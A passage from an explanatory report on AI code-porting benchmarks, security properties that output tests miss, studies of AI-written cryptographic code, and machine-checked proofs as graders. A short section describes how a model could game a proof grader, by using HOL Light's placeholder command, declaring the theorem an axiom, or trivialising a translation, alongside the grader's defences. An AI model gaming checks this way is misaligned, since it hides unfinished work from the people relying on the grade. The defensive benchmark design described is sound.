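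Yang and colleagues mostly automated the construction of the benchmark. A coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled each program and removed the source code, leaving only the user documentation. In a separate step, the agent wrote tests by reading the source and any existing tests, running the program on many inputs and recording what happened. As it worked, it measured how many lines of the program its tests had run, then wrote new tests to reach the rest. Each step could cost at most $3 per program.

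Automatically written tests can be too easy. One that checks only whether a program exits normally will pass almost anything that runs. Yang and colleagues therefore used a tool to flag weak tests and had the agent revise them. A dummy program that does nothing useful passed 18.5% of the tests written without these checks and 3.7% of those written with them. The researchers then deleted every test the dummy could still pass. The final set has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran 80% of the original's lines of code on average, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests.

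The researchers also discarded any test on which the original program's behavior varied between runs. For a cryptographic tool, this rule would exclude tests of key generation and of any encryption that uses fresh random numbers.

Several of the programs that Yang and colleagues highlight routinely process files or scripts from untrusted sources, including the PHP interpreter, the SQLite database, the FFmpeg media tools and the compression programs xz and zstd. None is a cryptographic library. FFmpeg and PHP were among the hardest targets for every model at release. They are also among the less thoroughly tested, since the generated tests ran 47% of FFmpeg's lines and 62% of PHP's. A perfect score on FFmpeg would therefore leave more than half of the original's code untested.

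Agents in ProgramBench can write their version in any language, and they chose Python in 36% of runs and C or C++ in 13%. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether AI can move old software into safer languages. Lieret (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 was the first model to solve a task completely, solving it in both C and Python at different reasoning settings. The tests scored the two versions equally, even though C is not memory-safe.

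Scores have risen a good deal since then. The table lists the five models with the highest average pass rates in Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), an independent evaluation last updated on 12 October 2026. The evaluation uses the same 200 programs, time limit and agent software as Yang and colleagues used.

| Model | Programs fully solved | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed | Average cost per program |
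|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 (18.5%) | 130 | 87.0% | $68.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 (5.5%) | 100 | 85.4% | $11.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 (3.0%) | 92 | 85.3% | $2.87 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 (2.5%) | 82 | 83.7% | $17.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 (7.0%) | 107 | 82.7% | $58.52 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5, which isn't among these five, fully solved 13 programs.

Counting only the programs that pass every test greatly magnifies the differences between these models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are less than two percentage points apart in the average share of tests passed, but Opus fully solved six times as many programs. Fable 5.1 has the lowest average of the five but the second-highest number of full solutions. Apparently it finishes the programs it can handle more thoroughly and does worse on the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol is nearly as good as Opus for a rough prototype, at about a twenty-fourth of the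 price. The number of full solutions is more informative for a buyer who needs a replacement that matches the original everywhere.

Scores for the Fable models call for some caution because Anthropic's safeguards sometimes pass a request intended for Fable to a less capable model. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* puts the rate of this fallback at 100% on ProgramBench for Fable 5, the predecessor of the model in the table. ProgramBench's instructions describe the task as a reverse-engineering benchmark, which may be enough to trigger safeguards against hacking. Fable 5's score of 2% may therefore belong partly or wholly to another model. It is unclear whether the same applies to Fable 5.1.

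### Why the two benchmarks disagreed

Both launch evaluations included Opus 4.7, which solved 56% of one benchmark and none of the other. A difference between models can't explain this gap, but the evaluation conditions differed in several ways.

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit on each attempt | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
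| Language | Set by the evaluators | Chosen by the agent |
| Output required | Identical text | Whatever each test checks, such as a phrase or a file |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ProgramBench's limits didn't hold the models back, although it allows only six hours of work and MirrorCode allows days. Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of 1,800 runs. Almost all the others ran out of time, and only one run used up its 1,000 steps.

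That seems right about the limits, but the agents may still have stopped too early. Opus 4.7 averaged $3.81 per ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on gotree. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. The agents that Li and colleagues tested on porting also stopped long before their four hours were up.

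Visible tests may explain much of the difference between the MirrorCode and ProgramBench results. A MirrorCode agent can call the scoring tool, see that 40 tests still fail and keep working. A ProgramBench agent has to come up with its own checks, and it won't notice a missing feature it hasn't thought of. The example tests also show which parts of a large program matter for the score. Comparing the two sets of results can't isolate this effect because many other conditions differ.

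The six-hour time limit matters more for newer models. Vals AI gives average running times of 5 hours 42 minutes for Kimi K3 and 5 hours 57 minutes for Qwen 3.8 27B, so many of their runs must have reached the limit. Opus 5.5 averages 2 hours 24 minutes. It costs about 18 times as much per program as Opus 4.7 did in the original evaluation, even though its price per token is slightly lower. Some of its improvement may therefore come from working longer on each program.

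ProgramBench may also be unfair in a way that a larger budget could not fix. The agent that wrote its tests had read the source code, while the agent being tested sees only the documentation and the program's behaviour. A test for a rare branch of the code may depend on an input that nobody would try without knowing the branch was there. MirrorCode's developers did much of their quality control by hand, but doing the same for ProgramBench's 200 programs would have taken enormous resources.

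Yang and colleagues answer that the agent can run the original program at any time, so it can find what a test expects by running the same command. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation. They also looked for tests that require incidental details, such as the exact rounding of a decimal. Only five programs seemed likely to output such details, and none of their tests depended on them.

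This shows the information is available, but an agent still has to find it. A program with 20 on-off options has more than a million combinations, before counting input files. Documentation can list every option but omit what happens when two conflict. The agent has to guess which combinations the hidden tests will use, while the test writer could read the source to see which ones the program treats specially.

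The scores also aren't directly comparable, because ProgramBench's zero refers to single attempts by individual models, while MirrorCode's 17 out of 25 takes the best result from many attempts in several languages. MirrorCode also includes small programs that every model can rebuild, and some of its larger targets, such as qsv_select, seem to be parts of bigger projects. ProgramBench includes all of FFmpeg. But its median program has only 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, so size alone can't explain why agents failed on all 200.

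The scores since May show that ProgramBench as a whole is not impossible. Opus 5.5 has fully solved 37 of the programs under the original limits, and at least one model has passed a quarter of the tests on every program. The uncertain cases are the 93 programs on which Opus 5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests but not all. For a program with the median 770 tests, that means between 1 and 38 failures. Some of these failures are probably mistakes that more careful experiments would have caught, and others may depend on behaviour that only a reader of the source would think to test.

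## Security properties that ordinary tests miss

An agent's program could pass every MirrorCode or ProgramBench test and still be unsafe, because those tests check only what a program prints, returns or writes to a file. An attacker can also time the program, read what it leaves in memory, predict its random numbers, or send it input that the test writers never tried.

### Constant-time behaviour

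In constant-time code, neither the branches taken nor the memory addresses accessed depend on secrets. Some programmers also avoid instructions that take longer for some values than for others, such as division on certain processors. The running time may still depend on public information, such as the length of a message.

In early 2026 Amazon fixed a timing leak in AWS-LC, the cryptographic library it recommends for its own services. The leak was in AWS-LC's implementation of AES-CCM, which encrypts a message and attaches an authentication tag, a short value computed from the message and the key. The recipient's program computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Rogers explains in *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* that AWS-LC compared the tags with a function that typically stops at the first byte that doesn't match. The time to reject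 a message therefore depended on how many bytes at the start of its tag were correct. AWS (2026) lists every version from 1.21.0 until the fix in 1.69.0 as affected.

The fix replaced that function with one that takes the same time regardless of where the first mismatch is. Such functions usually combine each pair of bytes so that a match gives zero, merge the results into one value, and check that value only at the end. The old and new code give the same answer for every message and tag, so no comparison of outputs could have found the fault.

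A port could easily introduce the same leak. The natural way to compare two byte arrays in Rust is `==`, which isn't guaranteed to run in constant time. A constant-time comparison in C looks like a clumsy loop, and a translator that aims for the idiomatic Rust DARPA wants may replace it with `==`. Experts miss such leaks too. Trail of Bits' *Go Crypto Libraries* (2025) summarises a 12-week review of the widely used cryptographic code that comes with Go. The security firm found six issues, three of them routines that did not run in constant time, though it rated all three as merely informational.

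Several kinds of tools test for timing leaks. Dudect runs a function many times on two sets of inputs and tests statistically whether the timings differ. TIMECOP instead tracks data marked as secret through the program and reports any branch or memory address that depends on it. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) includes a short TIMECOP test program that creates a key pair, marks every byte of the private key as secret, and then signs a random message.

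These tools run the compiled program, which matters because a compiler can undo the programmer's precautions. If a function must return x or y depending on a secret bit, a careful programmer avoids a branch by turning the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and computing (x & mask) | (y & ~mask). But some compilers recognise this pattern and replace it with a branch, which may be faster.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They compiled eight well-known cryptographic libraries for six processor types with many versions of the GCC and LLVM compilers, which gave 6,608 binaries and 44,604 combinations of binary and algorithm to test. Their tool emulates each program with different keys while holding everything else fixed, including the random numbers, so any change in the sequence of instructions or memory addresses must depend on the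 key. They found that compilers added leaks on every processor type and at every optimisation level, even to code whose source had been formally proven free of them. Rust's standard compiler uses LLVM, so Rust ports face the same risk.

This method can also miss leaks. Schneider and colleagues recorded only eight runs per test, so they could overlook a leak that few keys trigger. Because they fixed the random numbers, they also could not detect leaks of the one-time secrets that some signature schemes draw for each signature. One remedy for leaks that compilers introduce is to let programmers tell the compiler which code to leave alone. Trail of Bits developed such a feature for LLVM, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

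The processor can leak secrets even when the compiled code follows all the rules, for example by predicting which instructions come next and starting them early. Revizor, a tool from Microsoft, searches for such leaks. *AMuLeT* (2025) explains that Revizor starts from a written model of what a processor is supposed to reveal. It runs a program on many inputs, both in the model and on the real chip, and records which parts of the chip's cache the program disturbed. If two inputs should look identical to an observer according to the model but their cache records differ, the chip leaks more than it should. Microsoft is rewriting its own cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, and is extending Revizor to examine the library's compiled code for particular compilers and platforms.

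Benchmark designers could include timing checks in their grading, and agents can already work with such checks. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 write cryptographic code in SPARK, a subset of Ada. He made the timing checkers TIMECOP and dudect a pass/fail step in the agent's loop, reasoning that an agent can't be expected to achieve a property it gets no feedback on. The agents' code for AES and several key-exchange schemes passed. He reports no timing result for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that also handles a private key.

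### Erasing secrets from memory

A program should overwrite keys and passwords once it has finished with them. Otherwise a crash report, a saved copy of memory or a bug like Heartbleed may expose them much later. Skipping this step doesn't change the program's output.

Some library tests can detect some of the sensitive data that a port fails to erase. When an authentication tag is wrong, AWS-LC wipes the decrypted text from the caller's buffer before returning an error. TRACTOR's library tests check the state after each call, so they could detect a port that left the text in place. They would miss a copy of the key in a local variable or in freed memory.

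Compilers can also remove the wipe, because they often delete writes to memory that the program never reads again. C libraries therefore use special functions that the compiler has to leave in place. An agent that translates one of these functions into an ordinary loop that writes zeros may lose the protection without failing any test. The new language can cause other problems. Rust can copy a value's bytes when it moves the value, leaving the old copy behind, and Python gives programs no standard way to overwrite a string.

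To check for leftover key data, an evaluator can run the program with a recognisable key, save its memory after the function returns, and search it for the key's bytes. The search also has to include values that would reveal the key, such as the round keys AES derives from it.

There is little evidence on how well AI handles this. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 380 items about building cryptography into small devices, but only one of its 41 coding tasks is about erasing keys. In another item, models must say whether wiping a key immediately after use is enough to defeat an attacker who cuts the power and reads the memory chips. Wiping is not enough, because the chips keep their contents for a while after losing power and the attacker may cut the power before the wipe.

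### Quality of randomness

Fixing the random seed or discarding tests whose results vary makes outputs comparable, but it doesn't test the code that gathers unpredictable data in real use.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) mentions that a change the Debian project made to its copy of OpenSSL left keys guessable. After that change, which came to light in 2008, almost the only thing that varied between keys was the number the operating system gave to the running program, which had at most 32,768 values on a typical system. The keys still worked, and programs with correct copies of OpenSSL accepted signatures made with them.

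Statistical tests of random numbers look for bias and repeated patterns, and they would probably have passed each Debian key. But they can't show that the numbers are unpredictable. The SHA-256 digests of 1, 2, 3 and so on look random, but anyone who knows the method can compute the next one. A better check in the Debian case would have been to create many keys in separate runs and look for duplicates. If 32,768 keys are equally likely, generating a little over 200 gives an even chance of a duplicate.

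Many encryption methods also need a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, explain that in the common encryption method AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can let an attacker forge messages. Yet a program that always uses the same nonce will decrypt its own messages correctly, and it is easier to test than a secure one because its output is fixed. According to Trail of Bits, thousands of projects have reused a starting value because two popular AES libraries, aes-js and pyaes, supply one by default.

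A program can also lose randomness partway through a calculation. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports a critical fault of this kind, fixed by changing one line, in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. One of CIRCL's schemes encrypts a message under a policy such as "in the US and in the finance department". To enforce the "and", the program should split a secret s into a random number r and the remainder s − r, so that neither part reveals s on its own. CIRCL generated r but then overwrote it, so the two parts were s and zero. They still added up to s, and users could still open the messages they were entitled to read. But one part alone revealed the secret, and because of how CIRCL wrapped each policy, every user's key could open every message.

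This fault would never have shown up in tests of whether authorised users could decrypt, only in a test of whether unauthorised users could. Someone has to think of writing that second test. The more general check is to trace every key and nonce in the source code back to its origin. Elsayed and colleagues wrote an analyser that does this for nonces in simple Rust programs. It follows a nonce from one encryption to the next and looks for fresh random bytes in between. The operating system's random source normally has to be trusted, and the prover in Philipp's project does not check it.

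### Rejecting malformed input

Security software has to refuse input that is forged, incomplete or out of range. Comparing outputs can detect a failure to do so only if the tests include an input that the software wrongly accepts.

Amazon fixed another AWS-LC fault in version 1.69.0. A signed file can carry signatures from several people, and the library should check that each signer's certificate comes from a trusted authority. Rogers found that the code prepared this check for every signer inside a loop but ran it only once, after the loop ended, so it checked only the last signer. The library still handled files correctly if they had one signer or if all their signers were genuine, so tests that used only such files would miss the fault.

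One of the bugs zkSecurity found in CIRCL could also arise in a port. In some modes of an encryption standard called HPKE, both sides must already share a secret key, and the program should refuse to start without it. CIRCL's Go code listed two modes for this check with a vertical bar between them. In Go, the bar combines the mode numbers 1 and 3 into 3, so the program skipped the check in mode 1. In a Rust `match` statement, the same bar means "either of these". An agent that ported such a line from Rust to Go word for word would introduce the bug, and the code would still compile and work for every user who supplied a key.

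### The arithmetic of rare bugs

Random testing is a poor way to find faults that few inputs trigger. If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. For p = 2⁻³² and a million tests, the chance is about 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296, or 0.02%.

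| Share of inputs affected | Chance that a million tests find the fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 (2⁻⁸) | Almost 100% | 766 | Under a second |
| 1 in 65,536 (2⁻¹⁶) | Almost 100% | About 196,000 | About 3 minutes |
| 1 in 4.3 billion (2⁻³²) | 0.02% | About 12.9 billion | About 5 months |
| 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (2⁻⁶⁴) | 5 × 10⁻¹²% | About 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.8 billion years |

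Benchmarks use far fewer than a million tests per program. ProgramBench's median is 770. If those tests were random inputs, they would have only an even chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 1,100. The real odds are better because people and models choose test inputs more cleverly than random selection would, but attackers also choose their inputs deliberately.

Cryptographic code commonly has cases that a random input reaches with a probability like 2⁻³². Programs store very large numbers as a row of 32-bit or 64-bit words, and a mistake in carrying from one word to the next may matter only when a word is all ones.

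Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes two faults in elliptic, a JavaScript library with over 10 million downloads a week. One, a missing length check, makes the library reject some valid signatures because it loses the zeros at the start of a signed message's digest when it converts the digest to a number. According to the fault's public record, CVE-2024-48948, the digest must start with at least four zero bytes, which happens for about one message in 4.3 billion. The other fault, a missing check that numbers are within range, could let attackers forge signatures.

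### Project Wycheproof

Trail of Bits found both faults with Project Wycheproof, a public collection of test vectors that Google (2016) launched and volunteers now maintain. The vectors deliberately include the inputs on which cryptographic code tends to fail. Finding a message whose digest starts with four zero bytes takes about four billion attempts, but once someone has found one, any library can be tested on it in a fraction of a second.

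Each Wycheproof test vector comes with its own expected result, so the collection can also find faults that a port has copied from the original program. The vectors cover algorithms including AES, RSA and ECDSA, and attacks such as sending a point that isn't on the expected elliptic curve, according to openports.pl's *The security/wycheproof port*.

When Google launched Project Wycheproof, its set of test vectors for cryptographic libraries, it warned that "passing the tests does not imply that the library is secure". The vectors cover known attacks, so they may miss a mistake that nobody has made before. They also check only a library's outputs, so they would not have found the timing leak in AWS-LC or a key left in memory.

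Such collections are less helpful for less common algorithms. CIRCL includes a form of RSA in which several people hold shares of a signing key and combine them to sign. One step multiplies a fraction by a whole number, but CIRCL did the division first and threw away the remainder. In zkSecurity's example, people 1, 3 and 5 out of five sign together. The program should compute 120 × 15/8 = 225, but it rounded 15/8 down to 1 and got 120. If people 1, 2 and 3 sign, all the divisions are exact, so a test suite that always picked the first three people would pass even though the fault affects many other groups.

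### Studies of AI-written cryptographic code

Several studies have measured how often language models write insecure cryptographic code. They test short programs written from a brief description, not ports, and in most of the studies the model only has to call an existing library correctly.

In a 2026 study, Elsayed and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder, all old models now, for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt a message with one of two standard methods. They used four styles of prompt and collected ten samples for each combination of model, method and prompt, for a total of 240 programs. Only 56 (23.3%) compiled. The most common error was a call to a function that doesn't exist. The models could not use the compiler's messages to fix their programs, as a coding agent would, so the compile rate gives little idea of what an agent could do.

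The researchers' analyser flagged 32 of the 56 working programs, or 57%. All 32 used a shortcut that stops the program if decryption fails, which an attacker could exploit to crash it but not to read messages. Only two had critical faults. One reused a nonce, and the other had its key written into the source code. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers vary least, so the ten answers to each prompt were probably very similar.

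Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, ran a larger test in Python. They wrote 150 tasks in three versions each. One version encouraged an insecure shortcut, one gave no security advice, and one asked for good practice. Seven models answered every prompt five times, which gave 2,250 programs per model. The share of programs with at least one flaw ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 70.0%. Newer models have since replaced all three. Across all seven models, asking for secure code lowered the share only slightly, from 74.2% with the neutral prompts to 71.7%.

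These percentages depend heavily on the grader, GPT-4o, which used a list of 58 types of flaw. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on about 86% of the 210 programs they checked. It also counted a missing safeguard as a flaw unless the prompt had left that safeguard to someone else. Surprisingly, a small, old model did best, possibly because longer and more ambitious programs contain more for the grader to flag. The list of flaws includes comparing secrets with `==`, but Manolov and colleagues did not run the programs to measure timing.

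In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the older Llama 3.3 on 12 kinds of security task in Java. Among programs that compiled and used the required library, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's and 58.5% of Llama's misused it in a way that weakened security. GPT-5.5 made no such mistakes with digital signatures, but often did when deriving keys from passwords or storing them. A general instruction to write secure code cut GPT-5.5's misuse rate to 17.7%. When the researchers gave it descriptions of relevant known mistakes, they found none in 1,016 programs, although they were checking for the same mistakes they had described. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off and had only one attempt at each program, so an agent would probably do better.

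A port should contain fewer mistakes of this kind, because the original code settles most choices, such as the length of a key or where a nonce comes from. The greater danger is that the agent drops a precaution whose purpose isn't obvious from the code.

CESBench comes closer to testing that skill, because its coding tasks require models to write the algorithms themselves and follow security rules. One task is to multiply a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number without branching on the number's bits. Of the task's 19 checks, 14 test the answers and five examine how the program works, including whether it branches on a secret bit and whether the amount of work depends on how many bits are ones. The five strongest models, released between April and August 2026, failed 19 of their 205 attempts at the coding tasks. They failed most often by breaking a rule about how the program should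 work, although these rules also ban shortcuts such as calling a ready-made function. The checks for secret-dependent branches read the source code, so they would miss a branch added by the compiler.

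## Using a machine-checked proof as the grader

A proof can rule out rare faults that random tests miss, because it covers every input. In formal verification, someone proves that code meets a mathematical specification, and a program called a checker verifies each step of the proof. A benchmark could use the checker as its grader and give credit only for code that comes with a valid proof.

*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from s2n-bignum, a library of fast assembly routines that Amazon uses for cryptography. One step in verifying its SHA-3 code is to show that "p OR NOT q" equals "NOT (NOT p AND q)" for any machine words p and q. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit words, far too many to test. But these operations treat each bit position separately, so checking the four possible pairs of single bits is enough for words of any length. The proof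 takes two commands in HOL Light, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs).

### From a test to a theorem

A proof about a whole routine involves more:

- A specification defines the correct result for every input, usually by following a published standard.
- A model of the programming language or processor defines what each operation does, such as how an "add" instruction changes the registers.
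- The code supplies the sequence of operations.
- The proof connects the code to the specification, and the checker accepts or rejects it.

For a multiplication routine in s2n-bignum, the theorem is roughly that if two numbers are in certain places in memory when the routine starts, their product will be in another place when it ends. The proof divides the routine into segments and uses the processor model to work out how each one changes the registers and memory, with symbols such as x and y in place of actual numbers. If the routine loses a carry for even one pair of numbers, the theorem is false, and a sound checker will reject any attempted proof of it.

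The core of a checker is a small program that applies only the basic rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. Nobody has to read the proof either. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the theorem states the right property, it matters only that a proof exists.

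The labour of writing proofs used to be the main obstacle. Langley cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

A model can now do much of this work, even for a port. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. Its creator, de Moura, describes how a general-purpose AI model converted the C compression library zlib into Lean. The port passed zlib's test suite. The model then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs under a gigabyte.

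That theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressor makes files smaller. One that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a damaged or hostile file that its own compressor would never produce. The port needs both the tests and the proof because they check different things.

### What people still have to trust

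HACL* is a verified cryptographic library whose code ships in Firefox and Linux. Its developers prove the source code correct in a language called F*, and a tool then turns 245,000 lines of F* into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) explains that users still have to trust F*, the conversion tool, the C compiler and any unverified code the library calls. An error in any of these could make the running program wrong even though the proof is valid.

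Verifying the assembly directly removes the compiler from this list, which is one reason cryptographers work in assembly, according to Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*. The proof then depends on the model of the processor.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much material people can still have to trust when a machine checks the proof. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's standard implementation, working from its machine code. Their proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Lean checks the proof, so nobody needs to read it, but the 26,000 lines that must be trusted are several times as long as the SPHINCS+ library that Momeu's agent ported. Other projects could reuse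 the processor model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the agents verified a small program for one-to-one messaging built from the Signal library, rather than the whole library.

A proof also covers only the properties in its theorem. A proof that AWS-LC compares authentication tags correctly would have been valid despite the timing leak, because the leaky comparison gave the right answer. Constant-time behaviour and the erasure of keys from memory each need their own theorem.

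### Proving existing assembly correct

Rao and colleagues turned s2n-bignum's human-written proofs into a benchmark in March 2026. They extracted 2,284 theorems, removed the proofs and asked a model to write new ones in HOL Light. The code and its specification already exist, so the benchmark tests proof writing rather than porting. A model could do well on it without being able to write cryptographic assembly, or the reverse.

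The theorems range from general facts, which take a fraction of a second to check, to the correctness of whole routines, which can take hours. Rao and colleagues timed every original proof three times and used the results to set a limit on checking time for each problem, from two minutes to three hours. The model's thinking time does not count toward this limit.

They gave GPT-5.3-Codex one attempt at each theorem at two levels of reasoning effort.

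| What the theorem is about | Theorems | Proved at medium effort | Proved at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| General supporting facts | 562 | 59 | 66 |
| Operations on machine words | 311 | 26 | 27 |
| Registers and memory | 552 | 16 | 28 |
| Correctness of a whole routine | 859 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,284 | 101 (4.4%) | 121 (5.3%) |

The prompt contained the theorem and one worked example, but not the machine code the theorem referred to. The model couldn't run HOL Light, so it got no error messages. At high effort, only 766 of its answers were valid HOL Light expressions, including 48 of the 859 for whole routines. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a coding agent could do if it could run the checker as it worked.

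They also became outdated quickly. By October, Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Chaudhuri and colleagues published their proofs about Signal the following month.

A proof grader needs protection against shortcuts. HOL Light has a placeholder command that accepts any statement without proof, which people use for steps they haven't finished. A model could use that command, or it could declare the theorem an axiom, which the checker takes as given. Rao and colleagues' grader compares the list of axioms before and after each submission and marks any change as cheating. It also checks that the answer is a single valid expression, so that a model can't add extra commands.

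### Translation between proof assistants

For a port, the theorem can be that the new program behaves like the old one on every input. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, applies this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof. The book's definitions and theorems are in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and the task is to translate all 1,276 statements into Lean.

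A program called rocq-dove sets and grades each task:

1. It reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. The AI agent writes the Lean version.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two are equivalent.
5. The grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and doesn't rely on extra assumptions. If any check fails, the agent tries again.

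The grader needs a stricter definition of "equivalent" than the one mathematicians often use, which treats two types of data as equivalent if values can be converted from one to the other and back without loss. By that standard all true statements are equivalent, so an agent could translate "this compiler is correct" as "1 = 1". Theorem Labs therefore requires the parts of a statement to correspond as well as the whole. The grader also stops an agent from introducing a contradiction when it fills in details that the source leaves open. For example, the agent can't define the real numbers as an empty set while keeping the axiom that they aren't empty, because it could then prove anything.

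Models translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and the remaining 33 depended on them. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Agents never succeeded when they tried to translate a statement together with more than nine of its dependencies, so Theorem Labs gave them earlier verified translations to build on.

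Theorem Labs concludes that verified software can grow without more human review for each new piece, and that AI is improving at verification faster than expected. It bases the first conclusion on the design of rocq-dove, because people have to review the tool's method for generating theorems only once, and rocq-dove can then handle any Rocq source.

The size of the gain is less certain. Theorem Labs estimates that the verification would have taken people 2.5 years and reports a 350-fold speed-up. That comparison uses the 15 hours spent on the six hard statements, which exclude the work of building rocq-dove and the software around the agents. The 2.5 years is close to the result of dividing the book's roughly 6,000 lines by a historical average of 2,558 verified lines per person per year. The 97% isn't an ordinary solve rate, because Theorem Labs combined several models and tried hard statements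 repeatedly under different set-ups.

The material is also unusually convenient. The models have probably seen the textbook *Logical Foundations* in training, although proving a translation correct is different from anything in it. More importantly, Rocq and Lean are both built for exact reasoning. Grading a port from C to Rust this way would require precise models of both languages and a decision about what the port should do when the C program's behaviour is undefined.

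### A library written by models and one written by engineers

Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library written entirely by language models. Its developers, who also maintain widely used cryptographic libraries, announced it on 28 November. It implements every algorithm that pyca/cryptography, a popular Python library, uses, and it runs on six processor instruction sets: x86, x86-64, ARMv7, ARM64, PPC64le and RISCV64.

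The work starts with specifications in Lean, one for each algorithm and one for each instruction set. For every combination, models then write assembly and prove in Lean that the code computes the specified function and is constant-time. A model can try any optimisation, because a faster version counts only if its proofs pass. Writing assembly directly also avoids the timing leaks that Schneider and colleagues found compilers introducing.

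The developers call the library's performance "exceptional". They compared it with OpenSSL and AWS-LC on an AMD desktop processor and an Apple laptop chip, and also timed complete TLS connections. But they had optimised most for recent chips of these two kinds, so the results may not hold for the other instruction sets.

AI models also wrote the specifications, which people then reviewed. That review is essential because no proof shows that a specification matches the published standard or that a processor model matches the chip. For the same reason, the constant-time proofs don't rule out leaks that the processor model doesn't describe, such as those caused by the chip starting instructions early. The developers describe the library as an experiment that needs time and outside feedback.

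Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes how human engineers write Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used by Windows and Azure, without adapting the code to the proofs. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where agents write the proofs. In July, Microsoft released complete proofs for SHA-3 and for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Test versions of Windows already used the code.

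ML-KEM uses the number-theoretic transform (NTT) to put polynomials into a form that is quick to multiply. The Rust function for the NTT changes an array of 256 numbers in place. Aeneas translates it into a mathematical function that takes an array and returns either another array or an error, since Rust code can panic. The theorem is that for any valid input array, this function returns the same polynomial as the NTT in the specification.

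Agents also help write Microsoft's specifications, but the team checks them in several ways. Each specification follows the published standard line by line, so reviewers can compare the two. The specifications can also run as programs, so the team tries them on official test vectors. The team also proved that the NTT specification has the right mathematical meaning.

| | Verified Garbage | SymCrypt |
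|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Language models | Microsoft engineers |
| What the proofs cover | Assembly | A Lean translation of the Rust code |
| Properties proved | Correct results and constant-time behaviour | Correct results and safe execution |
| Algorithms | All those in pyca/cryptography | SHA-3 and ML-KEM, with more under way |
| Trusted besides the specifications and Lean | Models of six instruction sets | Aeneas, the Rust compiler and models of some processor instructions |

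Neither project is a benchmark, and both present finished work without counting failed attempts. Verified Garbage is the better evidence that models can write and verify a broad library once people have approved the specifications. SymCrypt is better evidence that the method suits production code, which changes over time. When engineers change the Rust, Microsoft can regenerate the Lean version, rerun the proofs, and have agents repair any that fail.

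### Specification errors and the libcrux dispute

If a specification is wrong, the checker will accept a program with the same mistake. This is the most common objection to formal verification, and a dispute over libcrux has supplied some examples. Libcrux is Cryspen's Rust cryptographic library, parts of which the company has verified in F*.

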